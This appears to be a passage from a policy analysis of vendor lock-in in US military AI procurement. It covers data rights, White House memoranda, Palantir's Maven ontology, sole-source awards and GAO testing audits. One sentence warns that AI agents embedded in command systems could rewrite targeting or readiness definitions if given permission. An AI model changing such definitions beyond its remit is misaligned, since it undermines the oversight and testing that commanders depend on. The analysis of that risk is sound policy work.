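The audit found that all five programs were still locked in for some of their maintenance, even though the military already has unlimited rights to "form, fit, and function" data. These data describe a part well enough to identify an interchangeable one, which makes them roughly the hardware version of a published interface. Some repairs required more detailed data, which the manufacturers controlled.

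The argument for open interfaces in AI is strongest when the replaceable part is a model. An open interface makes it easier to try a rival's model, and it lets an outside laboratory test a model on its own images without seeing the weights or the code. The laboratory still needs permission, and the rival's model still needs testing even if its format matches. The argument is weaker for a whole platform, because a rival would have to rebuild many connections at once. A shared format also doesn't define what a label like "threat" means.

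In a large concession, Sankar and colleagues would give the government unlimited or government purpose rights in "non-core" intellectual property, including interface documents and "all derivative logic, models, analysis". They don't explain whether "models" includes AI models tuned on government data. If it does, the government could give the tuned model in the earlier example to a laboratory, and even to a rival.

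### The White House memorandum and its exception

In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to write licenses that avoid lock-in and to keep the components needed to run and monitor a system available for as long as necessary. Contracts must include protections against lock-in, such as knowledge transfer from the vendor, portable data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing. They must also permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic inputs and outputs without its explicit consent.

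Several of the terms concern safety directly. Suppliers must give agencies the access and time needed for independent evaluations, though an agency may instead let the supplier run the tests under close monitoring. A contract can't prohibit an agency from sharing test results internally. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, and to require a return to the old version if the new one fails. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the supplier on the format of its data and a plan for any transfers.

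A contract with all of these terms would give the laboratory much of what it needs to run its test, and would also give a rival much of what it needs. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts.

But it does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that an agency buys as a component of a national security system. The legal definition of a national security system, reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes systems for commanding forces, equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, and systems critical to military or intelligence missions. It also includes systems the government keeps classified for defense or foreign policy reasons. Systems for routine business, such as payroll or personnel management, do not qualify on the basis of being critical to a mission.

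The memorandum therefore binds the Pentagon when it buys an AI tool for ordinary office work, but not when it buys targeting software for the XM-30. The Maven Smart System is almost certainly exempt too, as is the NGA's Maven program, since the NGA is an intelligence agency. Military buyers can still copy OMB's terms, but OMB doesn't require them to for the systems where a failed test would matter most.

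In June 2026, President Trump issued a separate policy for national security systems, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to update their procurement so they can quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. It also requires testing and evaluation, and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The approval requirement could help with safety because suppliers would have to tell the government about major updates before making them.

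NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the terms on data rights and portability in OMB's M-25-22. It gave officials 90 days to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems and required them to keep it close to the civilian rules where appropriate, but the rules it names as a model are in M-25-21, OMB's companion memorandum on how agencies use AI. A military contract could therefore stop a supplier from switching off its model and still leave the government without the labels and interface documents it would need to replace that supplier.

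## Proprietary ontologies

Even with the labels and interface documents, a new supplier might not know what the old platform counted as a threat or a ready unit. Those definitions are part of the platform's ontology, the formal categories, relations and rules it uses to interpret data. If the government keeps its records but loses the ontology, another company's platform can classify the same records differently.

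### What an ontology contains

An ontology has a different role from a database schema, a data format or an AI model, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose an image-recognition model, trained on examples, labels a vehicle "launcher" with 80 percent confidence. A data format, such as JSON, lets the model send this result to the platform in a form the platform can read, and the database schema provides a column to store it in. The ontology determines whether a launcher identified with 80 percent confidence counts as a threat and who gets an alert about it.

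Much of an ontology looks like a schema. *Core concepts*, part of the documentation for Palantir's Foundry data platform, compares an object type to a dataset, an object to a row, a property to a column and a link type to a join between tables. In the example from Palantir's *Types reference*, Airport is an object type, LHR is an object of that type, and "country" is one of its properties.

The rest of the ontology goes beyond a schema. An action type defines a set of changes that a user can make at once, along with any side effects. A function is code that can take objects as input and return a result, and roles determine who may use or change each part. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* states that the Ontology is "not a semantic layer", because it combines data with logic, action and security. If that is right, a customer who leaves would have to rebuild the logic, actions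 and security rules as well as the data definitions.

### Is the unit ready within 72 hours?

The Pentagon now uses the Maven Smart System for readiness data, as Croxton reports. Take an imaginary company of 14 tanks. According to the maintenance records, ten tanks work. Two are waiting for a part that will arrive in 48 hours and takes six hours to fit, and two need a part with no delivery date. The platform might process these records as follows:

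1. It turns each record into a "tank" object and links it to the company and to any order for parts.
2. A rule counts a tank as available if it works now or will work within 72 hours. Twelve tanks qualify.
3. Another rule calls the company ready if at least 85 percent of its tanks are available. Twelve out of 14 is 86 percent, so the company is ready.
4. If one more tank breaks down for good, the figure falls to 79 percent and brigade headquarters gets an alert.

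Suppose the Army moves the maintenance records to a rival platform without the definitions. All 14 records arrive intact, but the rival's engineers have to decide whether a tank waiting for a part counts as available. If they count only the tanks that work today, availability is 71 percent and the company isn't ready. If the links between tanks and part orders were lost in the move, the engineers can't apply the old rule even if somebody remembers it. Brigade headquarters also gets no alerts until somebody writes a new alert rule.

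Neither definition is wrong. A commander who needs the tanks tonight would prefer the second, but she could make a bad decision if she mistook it for the first.

### What a customer could take to a rival

Palantir lists several ways to get data out of Foundry, including exports and a standard storage interface for copying datasets. Copying the datasets doesn't copy the ontology's definitions, which Foundry stores separately in what Palantir's *Ontology architecture* calls the Ontology Metadata Service.

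Customers can probably also extract many of the definitions. Palantir offers a Python toolkit that gives programs access to object types, link types and action types, and a customer with the right permissions could presumably use it to list them all. Customers write functions in general-purpose languages such as Python and TypeScript, so they could copy that code too.

But before a rival could run what it receives, it would have to rebuild every action, alert and permission in its own software and rewrite the parts of functions that rely on Palantir's libraries. This might take an afternoon for one tank company, but for a platform as large as Maven it could be one of the largest switching costs, especially if nobody recorded the reason for each rule.

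### Kamien's argument

The US military has let contractors take over the definitions its commanders rely on, argues Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*. He runs Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, and he discloses an interest in defense contracting outcomes. His argument has four steps:

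1. Commanders see a crisis through the platform's categories, which in effect become doctrine.
2. Vendors own those categories, and the engineers who write them often lack operational or regional expertise.
3. The categories and thresholds can change without institutional review, and AI coding tools make this happen faster.
4. Rules on open interfaces don't cover definitions.

Kamien concedes that the military may have to accept some platform lock-in. He wants the military to own the definitions of its terms and keep them separate from the software, so that it can change tools without changing what the terms mean.

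The first step is plausible, because a commander who sees only "ready" or "not ready" can't tell which tanks the platform counted. But Kamien's evidence that commanders don't question the categories is mostly his own experience. He says that most senior leaders assume the categories reflect published doctrine and that few have seen the ontology. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly warns that commanders may become too willing to defer to AI recommendations, but neither Kamien nor the center measures how often this happens.

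Kamien also imagines a regional analyst who recognizes an adversary's preparations for a crisis while the platform, calibrated for a different adversary, shows no warning. Because the categories are proprietary, she can't show her commander where the platform's assumptions differ from hers. This is a good example of the danger, but she lacks permission to read the definitions, which a contract could give her even if the vendor kept ownership of them.

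### Who writes the definitions in Maven?

The second step combines ownership of the platform, ownership of the definitions and the ability to edit them. Palantir owns the platform, but Kamien quotes no contract that gives the company ownership of the definitions, and there is some evidence that government staff write at least some of them.

Palantir's *Key Takeaways*, from a training course, describes customers creating object types and links themselves. In March 2026, the Operational Data Team at US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF) drafted rules for ontology engineers, which appear on a Maven training site marked as unofficial. The draft (USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team, 2026) explains when to treat something as an entity, an event or a state that changes over time, with a unit's readiness as one example. The team's *Glossary* (2026) matches general data terms to their Foundry equivalents,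 which could also help soldiers who later had to learn another platform.

The Pentagon has also looked outside Palantir for definitions. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Issues Inaugural Industry Challenge to Develop Data Ontology for Enterprise Workflows* reports that the CDAO asked industry to help develop a global logistics ontology for Maven.

So Kamien's claim looks too broad for readiness and logistics, but it could still be right about targeting, where much less is public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that from 2022 until March 2026, the CDAO paid for the platform's licenses while the NGA handled production of computer-vision models. It isn't publicly clear who wrote the rules that determined which of those models' labels appeared as threats on a commander's screen.

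As with tuned weights and training labels, the government's rights to a definition would depend on the contract, even if its staff could edit the definition. An Army team could write every rule itself and, when the license ended, have only the parts it had already copied out.

### Can definitions change without review?

Palantir's software has tools that could support a review. Roles can limit who changes each object type, and knuckles-team's *Palantir Foundry Ontology*, a set of third-party notes on the company's documentation, mentions versioned functions and separate branches of an ontology. It is not clear whether the Pentagon uses these tools consistently in Maven or who has to approve a changed definition. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), the new director's official biography describes her job as helping to expand and integrate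 the platform across the joint force.

The Army team's draft has each readiness record include the time of a change and who made it. This is useful, but it tracks changes to a unit's status, not to the definition of "ready". If somebody lowered the threshold from 85 to 70 percent, a dozen units might become ready overnight without any repairs, and the log might show the status changes but not the reason for them.

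Kamien acknowledges that program offices may have boards that control changes to their own systems. He objects that nobody is responsible across programs, so three programs can define readiness in three different ways. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the claim that definitions change without review.

He also warns that AI coding tools can rename categories or merge thresholds while tidying up code, but he gives no case from a military platform. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to embed AI agents in command systems such as Maven, which may increase the risk. An agent could rewrite a definition only if it had permission, so the risk depends partly on how carefully the Pentagon assigns roles.

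### Why open interfaces don't solve the problem

Kamien's fourth step is the strongest. Two platforms can both follow the modular open systems approach and still classify the 14 tanks differently, because one can send the status "ready" to the other while each applies a different rule for what counts as ready.

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan a move to modern data formats for command and weapon systems. The 2024 provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, names JSON and two similar formats. These formats would make maintenance records easier to move, but they wouldn't define whether a tank waiting for a part counts as available. A program office that recognizes this gap could require the supplier to document its definitions along with its interfaces.

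### What a tester needs

Suppose an outside laboratory shows a targeting platform 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the platform wrongly flags 50 of them as threats. The laboratory can count these false alerts even if the platform's ontology is secret, but the result is hard to interpret without the ontology's definitions.

Perhaps the model mistook a fire engine for a launcher in ten of the 50 cases, which is a model error. In the other 40, it correctly recognized a cargo truck, but a rule in the ontology treated any cargo truck near a known launch site as a threat, which is a category error. Retraining the model could remove at most ten of the false alerts, while changing that one rule could remove 40. A laboratory that sees only the alerts can't tell which fix to recommend. If it tested only the model, it would find an error rate of 1 percent, although soldiers using the platform would get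 false alerts for 5 percent of civilian vehicles.

The laboratory also needs the definitions to stay fixed. If "near" meant within 500 meters during its test and somebody changes this to two kilometers a month later, there could be several times as many false alerts, even though the model's weights are the same. The government would miss this change if it checked only whether the fielded model is the one the laboratory tested.

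NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum, requires a company to get the government's approval for a material change to an AI system, but lawyers could dispute whether widening a radius is material. The rule wouldn't apply if a soldier had made the edit.

To avoid these problems, the tester needs permission to read the definitions, a version number that covers the model and the definitions together, and notice when either changes. The government can get all of this without owning the ontology, and ownership doesn't guarantee any of it, because the government's own staff may edit the rules without keeping old versions. Lock-in matters when the supplier controls access to the definitions and the government can't credibly threaten to switch suppliers if it is refused access.

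Some errors come from outdated facts. Kamien gives the example of a database that still lists a building as a military facility after it has become an elementary school. He proposes giving each such entry an expiry date, after which someone must verify it again before anyone uses it in an operation. He argues that the military can't require this if the vendor controls the ontology. The military could presumably still ask for expiry dates in a contract, but a vendor that is hard to replace could refuse or charge a high price.

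### Shared definitions can make models easier to replace

An ontology may reduce the military's dependence on any one AI developer. If every image-recognition model must return the same categories, an office can apply the same rules to two models, compare their mistakes and replace the worse one without changing users' screens and alerts. By 2023, Palantir had built its software to work with several models. *Integrated AI* describes a control panel the company showed that year, which offered three language models.

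But the office would now depend more on the platform, since switching to another would mean rebuilding every definition the office had added. A proprietary ontology can therefore make it easier to leave a company like OpenAI and harder to leave Palantir.

### What Congress ordered in section 1504

Congress addressed the lack of common definitions by creating a department-wide Data Ontology Governance Working Group in Section 1504 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The group's purpose is to "expand data interoperability, enhance information sharing, and enable more effective decision making" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

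The members are senior officials responsible for digital matters, IT, data, intelligence and acquisition, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary of the final bill. They must develop ontologies for particular domains, name a lead for each functional area and set up standard processes for ownership, access and maintenance. The law gave the department until June 1, 2026 to establish the group. The group must issue a department-wide policy by June 1, 2027 and fully implement it a year later.

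There is little public sign of progress. In March 2026 Kamien called the effort "nascent" and wrote that the command platforms most in need of common definitions were not yet part of it. The first deadline has passed, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that the group exists. The Department of the Air Force's 2026 *DAF Data Strategy* lists the Pentagon's data strategy for that year as "pending". Kamien places the new ontology work under the chief data officer. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push* describes the new officer as focused on running AI projects and working with the leading AI labs, so he may have less time for ontology.

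Even if the group meets its deadlines, it may not help testers much. Akin Gump's summary mentions no requirement that suppliers disclose their definitions or give notice of changes. Section 1533 of the same act assigns a separate team to write standards and testing procedures for AI models. Unless the two groups work together, both could easily miss a category error like the one with the cargo trucks.

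### Definitions the government could use instead

The working group could start from Basic Formal Ontology, a published set of very general categories on which people can build more specific ones. It distinguishes, for example, between things that persist, such as a tank, and things that happen over time, such as a repair. It doesn't define what makes a tank company ready, so the military would have to add all its own concepts.

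Kamien describes the Joint Doctrine Ontology as a proof of concept from the 2010s that translated definitions from the military's joint publications into machine-readable form. He recommends using it as a model, building on Basic Formal Ontology, and writing the result in standard languages that no single vendor owns. He says each element should answer a question that commanders ask, such as whether a unit can deploy within 72 hours. A board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars would approve the definitions and record every change.

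According to Kamien, the project also exposed the main difficulty, which is turning doctrine that leaves room for judgment into the exact rules that software needs. A manual might define a unit as ready if it can carry out its mission, but someone still has to decide whether a unit with two tanks waiting for a part qualifies. Kamien says vendors' engineers currently make such decisions without adequate oversight.

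An error in a common definition could also affect everyone who uses it, or the definition could suit a tank company and make no sense for a field hospital. The board could agree on what "ready within 72 hours" means in general and let each service set its own thresholds, as long as the service recorded them where testers and other users could find them.

Programs may also ignore a common ontology if nobody requires them to use it. Defense and intelligence agencies already have a joint ontology working group with Basic Formal Ontology on its agenda, but it only makes recommendations and "does not seek to dictate compliance", according to slides from a workshop on satellite ground systems (GSAW, 2024). Section 1504 goes further by requiring a department-wide policy, but the policy would change Maven only if program offices also wrote it into their contracts with Palantir.

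## Sole-source awards and enterprise agreements

A program office that wants Palantir to document its definitions is most likely to get that promise while other companies are bidding for the same work. The federal Competition in Contracting Act requires "full and open competition" unless one of seven exceptions applies (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A sole-source award is a contract that an agency gives to one company without competition.

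### When an agency can skip the competition

Section 3204 of Title 10, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Use of Procedures Other Than Competitive Procedures*, lists the military's exceptions to competitive contracting. One applies when only one responsible source, or a small number of them, can supply what the agency needs and no other type of product would do. An agency can end up in this position because it lacks data rights. But under *Subpart 6.3* of the FAR, as it stood before a recent overhaul, a company's patents, copyrights or limited data rights don't justify a sole-source award on their own. An office that never got the rights to its targeting model would also have to show that no rival's model meets its needs.

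The same exception covers follow-on work, where the law comes close to recognizing lock-in. An agency can treat the original supplier of a major system or a highly specialized service as the only source if switching would probably cause unacceptable delays, or duplicate costs that competition wouldn't recover. In the earlier notation, the agency is saying that the switching cost *S* is larger than *d*, the amount by which a rival's offer is better. However, the legal test covers only cost and delay, so it leaves out the safety terms included in *d*.

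The urgency exception is for needs so pressing that the government would be "seriously injured" if it had to invite every possible bidder. An urgent contract can last only as long as it takes to meet the emergency and award the next contract competitively, and normally no more than a year. The office can write its justification after the award, but it must still seek offers from as many companies as practicable.

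Section 3204 doesn't apply to other transaction (OT) agreements, including the production awards that can follow a competitively awarded prototype without a new competition. Some OTs have had no competition at all. *The Pentagon awarded $350M to a firm* (Davis and Faturechi, 2026) reports that the department set up a $281 million no-bid consulting deal as an OT, which shocked the experts interviewed for the article.

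A contracting office cannot legally justify a sole-source contract by citing poor planning or funds that are about to expire. If an office fails to prepare for the end of a license, it cannot use the deadline as a justification.

### Who checks the decision

For most sole-source contracts, the contracting officer must write a justification and certify that it is accurate. It has to include:

- what the agency needs
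- which exception applies, and why
- a finding that the expected cost is fair and reasonable
- the market survey, or the reason for not doing one
- any companies that expressed interest in writing
- anything the agency may do to remove barriers to competition before it buys again

Nothing on the list concerns testing. The last item could still help a dependent buyer, because an office could use it to commit to buying the interface documents or labels that a rival would need.

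Larger sole-source awards need a more senior official's approval, but Congress raised the thresholds sharply in 2025. A $60 million award used to need approval from the head of the buying organization, but now that organization's competition advocate can approve it. The contracting officer alone can approve awards of $10 million or less, according to a table in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026). George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) predicts that the rewritten FAR will also make sole-source awards easier to justify.

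The agency must publish the justification within 14 days of the award, or 30 days for urgent purchases, though it can withhold exempt information. A company that wanted the work can then protest to GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. The Federalist Society's *Independent Review of Procurements Is Worth It* notes that the standard of review already favors the government. According to a decision excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 6.303*, GAO doesn't object if the agency's reasons are reasonable, even if the protester disagrees with them. A laboratory concerned about a missing test can't protest, because it never wanted to supply the system.

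### Creating dependence and recording it

Sole-source awards and lock-in can each occur without the other. An office that urgently buys six months of a chatbot through a sole-source award may have no trouble dropping it. A heavily dependent office can hold an open competition in which only its current supplier bids. The contract database HigherGov lists a July 2025 Army order to Palantir, worth up to $2.3 million, as full and open competition with one bid. The single bid doesn't prove the Army was locked in, but it shows that a contract listed as competed may have involved no choice between suppliers.

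Some sole-source awards reflect an agency's existing dependence on a vendor. The agency makes this explicit in a follow-on justification, where it has to argue that switching would cost too much. Other awards create dependence, such as the first contract for a platform that thousands of people then learn to use.

In October 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement canceled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for the system that tracks visa screening, and moved the work onto Palantir's Foundry platform. The agency gave no price, schedule or reason for the selection in its published justification, according to Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*. An existing platform is often the easiest place to put a new system, and each system an agency adds makes the platform harder to leave.

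Competitive awards can also lead to lock-in. In September 2026, after a six-week selection, the Army chose Palantir over other bidders for a $48.1 million contract for software to manage ammunition. The software will consolidate nine older platforms, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*. In a few years, the Army could depend on Palantir for this work as much as it would have after a sole-source award.

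### Palantir's contracts from 2016 to 2026

Palantir was once an outsider in defense procurement and used procurement law to enter the market. It sued over the Army's plans to develop a new version of its battlefield intelligence system, and in 2016 a federal court ruled that the Army had to consider commercial products first. Fortune's *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement* describes the bitter fight. In 2019 Palantir won work on that system in a competition, potentially worth over $800 million across ten years, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*. Palantir used the same argument in May 2026, when it protested that the Defense Intelligence Agency was refusing to consider a commercial product for its data analytics, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

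The sums in the rest of this history are easy to confuse. A contract's ceiling is the most the government can order under it, an obligation is money the government has legally committed, and a budget request is what the department asks Congress for. Palantir, for example, has received $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024, about half of it without competition, according to figures in Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. The ceilings of just two of its defense contracts total more than $11 billion.

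The smaller of these is for Maven. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract with a ceiling of $480 million (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was to take the Maven Smart System from a prototype with few operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands and the Joint Staff. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing expected demand.

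The larger of the two is the Army's enterprise agreement of July 31, 2025. An enterprise agreement is one long contract through which many offices buy a company's products on terms agreed in advance. This one merged 75 contracts, 15 of them prime contracts, and lasts up to ten years. Other defense agencies can also use it. The U.S. Army (2025) announced a ceiling of $10 billion but said it was not committing to spend any of it. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) notes that the Army had canceled plans for a $10 billion software development competition four months earlier. The agreement and the competition were not necessarily for the same work.

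On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it an established place in the budget. All Maven contracts were to move to the Army agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

The budget has grown faster than the ceilings. The program that pays for Maven licenses planned to spend $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested over $2 billion, including more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, and it plans to ask for over $1.9 billion in each of the next four years. These figures come from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The one-year request for Maven exceeds the raised ceiling that was supposed to last until 2029. If Congress approved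 all five years, the program would get more than $9.6 billion, close to the Army agreement's $10 billion ceiling. Some of that money would pay for cloud computing and other companies' applications, but the ceiling also has to cover Palantir's other work for the military.

In September 2026, the AI chief told Croxton that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. If staff could restart one of the old systems within a month, the department would have a fallback. Once the old systems are deleted and their operators move to other jobs, the department would have to buy several replacements to leave Maven, or find another platform that does everything they did.

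### The "Funding Palantir" memo

In a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir", issued on August 4, 2026, Feinberg told the acquisition chief and the comptroller to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for further funding through 2028. He credited the company with helping the department understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*).

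Feinberg didn't specify which products the money would buy or which budgets it would come from. Defense One points out that he also didn't name a contract or cite any of the legal grounds for skipping a competition. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* that Feinberg started with the supplier, although a department usually starts by writing down what it needs.

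A department official told Vincent that the directive was "standard practice" and that the department routinely issues similar memos about other companies, but declined to name any.

The memo's omission of a legal ground doesn't show that the department broke the competition rule. Offices may be able to order the software through the Army's agreement without justifying a new sole-source contract, and they wouldn't publish a justification in an internal memo. The bigger concern is that the memo weakens the department's bargaining position. Officials whose boss has told them to find up to $243.9 million for Palantir will struggle to convince the company that they might spend it elsewhere, and Palantir knows about the instruction because the memo leaked.

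### The case for one big agreement

The U.S. Army expects its agreement to save money through volume discounts and the elimination of resellers' fees, and to get software to soldiers faster. GAO found that offices buy AI without knowing what terms other offices got, and a single contract could also help with that problem. A team that negotiates for every office has more business to offer in return for a testing clause, and every office can benefit from the result.

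Safety can also be a reason to choose a single platform. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that even the best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" in which analysts switch between eight disconnected screens. People can make mistakes when they copy a target's location from one system to another. A single platform also needs only one security approval, and testers can concentrate on it.

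Much of Maven's growth may reflect user satisfaction. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it".

Volume discounts can also make it harder for rivals to compete for part of a buyer's orders. Suppose the Army's orders from Palantir come to $1 billion a year at list price, and it gets 10 percent off everything if it orders at least that much, so it pays $900 million. If it moves $100 million of those orders to a rival, it loses the discount and still pays Palantir $900 million for the rest. The rival would have to work for free to match the deal. The Army didn't give its discount formula in the announcement. If each discount applies only to purchases above some threshold, the effect is much smaller.

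Critics worry more about oversight. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon has access to the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rush to make Maven a program of record had probably left security flaws. A single platform also spreads mistakes more widely. A bad update to Maven could affect every command at once, instead of only the users of one of eight separate systems.

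### Why so few companies bid

Contracts awarded without competition made up 14.8 percent of federal awards in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6 percent a year earlier, according to Defense One. *Winning by Default* (Kang and Miller, 2021) offers an explanation other than lock-in for why agencies get so few bidders.

The study covers federal contracts for IT and telecommunications from fiscal years 2004 to 2015, each worth between $150,000 and $1 million. Its main sample has 2,375 contracts that agencies negotiated competitively and 4,606 that they chose to award without competition. The average contract drew 1.6 bids.

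In their model, the agency doesn't know whether a seller's costs are low or high. It can pay to search for more sellers or negotiate with the one it has. When it negotiates, it offers a choice of contracts designed so that a low-cost seller picks a firm fixed price and a high-cost seller picks a price that depends on how the work turns out. A skilled negotiator can therefore get a good deal even from a single bidder.

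Kang and Miller estimated that 94 percent of potential sellers had low costs. Eliminating the risk of a high-cost seller would have been worth about $4,500 per contract on average, and finding one more bidder cost about $1,700. They also simulated a rule that made agencies open every contract to competition and search hard enough to expect at least two bids. In the simulation, the rule added 0.8 bids per contract and cut the price by $950, or less than 0.3 percent, but the extra searching and soliciting cost nearly $1,400.

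A single bid is weak evidence of lock-in, because the agency may have had good reason to stop looking for other bidders. In a broader sample of contracts that agencies chose not to compete, they gave follow-on work as the main reason for only 6 percent and patents, copyrights or brand for 64 percent. Some of the cases in that second group may also involve lock-in, like the Agriculture Department's Microsoft-only purchase.

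The study also excludes the contracts that matter most here: those above $1 million and all those with indefinite quantities, the type the Pentagon used for Maven in 2024. An office that buys $300,000 of network equipment has much less to relearn than a command that changes its targeting platform. Kang and Miller measured prices and delays, not safety, and a second bidder who lowers the price by only $950 might still agree to a test that the first refuses.

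### When the buyer can still add safety terms

The government can still negotiate some terms after signing a ten-year enterprise agreement. The supplier will want more from the government during that time, and the government can ask for safety terms in return. Its leverage depends on what would happen if it refused the supplier's request.

| Moment | What the supplier wants | If the government refuses |
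|---|---|---|
| Before signing | The agreement itself | Offices keep their old contracts or buy elsewhere |
| Adding users or programs | New orders | Current users carry on and new ones wait |
| Raising the ceiling | Room for more orders | Orders continue until they reach the old ceiling |
| Renewing current users' licenses | Continued revenue | Users lose the system unless a replacement is ready |

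A buyer that can't credibly threaten to leave a supplier can often still threaten not to expand its contract. In the earlier example, a testing clause is worth $30 million to the government and would cost the supplier $10 million, but the government won't leave over it because switching platforms would cost $80 million. Suppose the government also plans to add three commands, which would earn the supplier $40 million in profit, and going without the expansion would cost the government $15 million. The government can credibly threaten to cancel the expansion because the clause is worth more to it, and the supplier would accept the clause to keep the expansion. The government then gets its test even though it is still locked in, but it should make sure the clause also covers its existing users.

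The government usually can't add such a clause by itself. Kang and Miller explain in an appendix that agreements for new work and supplemental agreements need both sides' signatures. But if the contract has the usual clauses, the government can exercise an option, add funding or end the contract without the supplier's signature. It can therefore withhold the next option or order until the supplier signs an agreement that includes the clause.

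The Pentagon has had several of these opportunities with Palantir. It raised Maven's ceiling by about $800 million in 2025, signed the Army agreement two months later, and then ordered the transfer of all the Maven contracts. In his March 2026 memo, Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for Maven, and the transfer gave officials a chance to write those standards into the new orders.

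The expansion planned for fiscal 2027 is a bigger opportunity. Palantir has a lot to lose, since federal contracts brought in $809 million of its $1.9 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Defense One. Congress could also make part of the $1.5 billion conditional on independent tests. But a threat to hold back orders works only if Palantir believes it, and Feinberg's instruction to find money for the company makes it less believable. Once every command has Maven, most remaining orders are renewals, and refusing one means taking the system away from people who use it every day.

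## What testing and transparency the Pentagon has obtained

GAO's most detailed audit of federal AI purchases includes no case in which an agency went without a test because a supplier it depended on refused one. When agencies lacked tests or usable requirements, it was mostly because they were in a hurry or didn't know what to ask for. This is some evidence against the argument that dependence on suppliers weakens testing, though the audit was unlikely to catch such a refusal.

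### Thirteen purchases and six problems

For the audit, published in April 2026, GAO examined four AI purchases at the Department of Defense, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration (GSA). Auditors read 44 contracts and other agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, described problems in six areas:

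- finding experts, such as data scientists and software engineers
- protecting government data and getting the right data rights
- buying fast enough to keep up with the technology
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing early and continuing to test
- understanding prices and total costs

The list does not include lock-in, although trouble with data rights or prices can be a symptom of it. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so nobody can generalize from them to the rest of the government. The four defense cases came from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. All the contracts predate the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, and the sample did not include the Maven Smart System, where lock-in is most likely. GAO also learned about the problems mainly from officials, who may never ask for a test if they expect the supplier to refuse it.

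Testing AI is hard even with a cooperative supplier. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests don't exist yet because AI services vary so much. A model can also become less reliable after the purchase, so the buyer has to keep testing it.

### Maven's terms improved over time

The vague requirements in the NGA's early Maven contracts left officials little to enforce. Suppose a contract calls for an improved detection model every week but doesn't define "improved". A vendor could deliver a model that finds a few more trucks but raises twice as many false alarms, and the government would have no clear grounds to reject it.

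Haste is the best explanation, according to the officials themselves, and a lack of expertise probably contributed. Maven has since set up mixed teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers and cybersecurity experts.

Pentagon officials added increasingly specific requirements to the follow-on contracts, including metrics for the models' performance. Lock-in explains this poorly, because it should have made the terms best at the start, when the department had invested little in any vendor, and worse as the department grew more dependent. Officials also gave small contracts to several AI vendors and tried out their products before making larger commitments, which is a cheap way to keep rivals available. GAO doesn't report what the performance metrics are or whether any vendor has failed to meet them, so it is hard to know how much safer the models became.

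### The disaster agency was short of time

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract for its disaster-planning tool because a new one would have taken too long to meet the agency's deadlines. In doing so, it gave up the chance to require later tests of the tool. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award.

So FEMA could either get the tool soon without the testing clause or wait for it. Haste again explains the missing test better than lock-in does, although the slow procurement process is partly to blame.

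FEMA staff noticed that the model they used to assess storm damage from aerial images struggled to distinguish between types of dwellings, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't document this, so other FEMA staff who used the same contract might not have known about the weakness. FEMA extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months but has since retired the system.

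### The Army refused a license and bought its own testing

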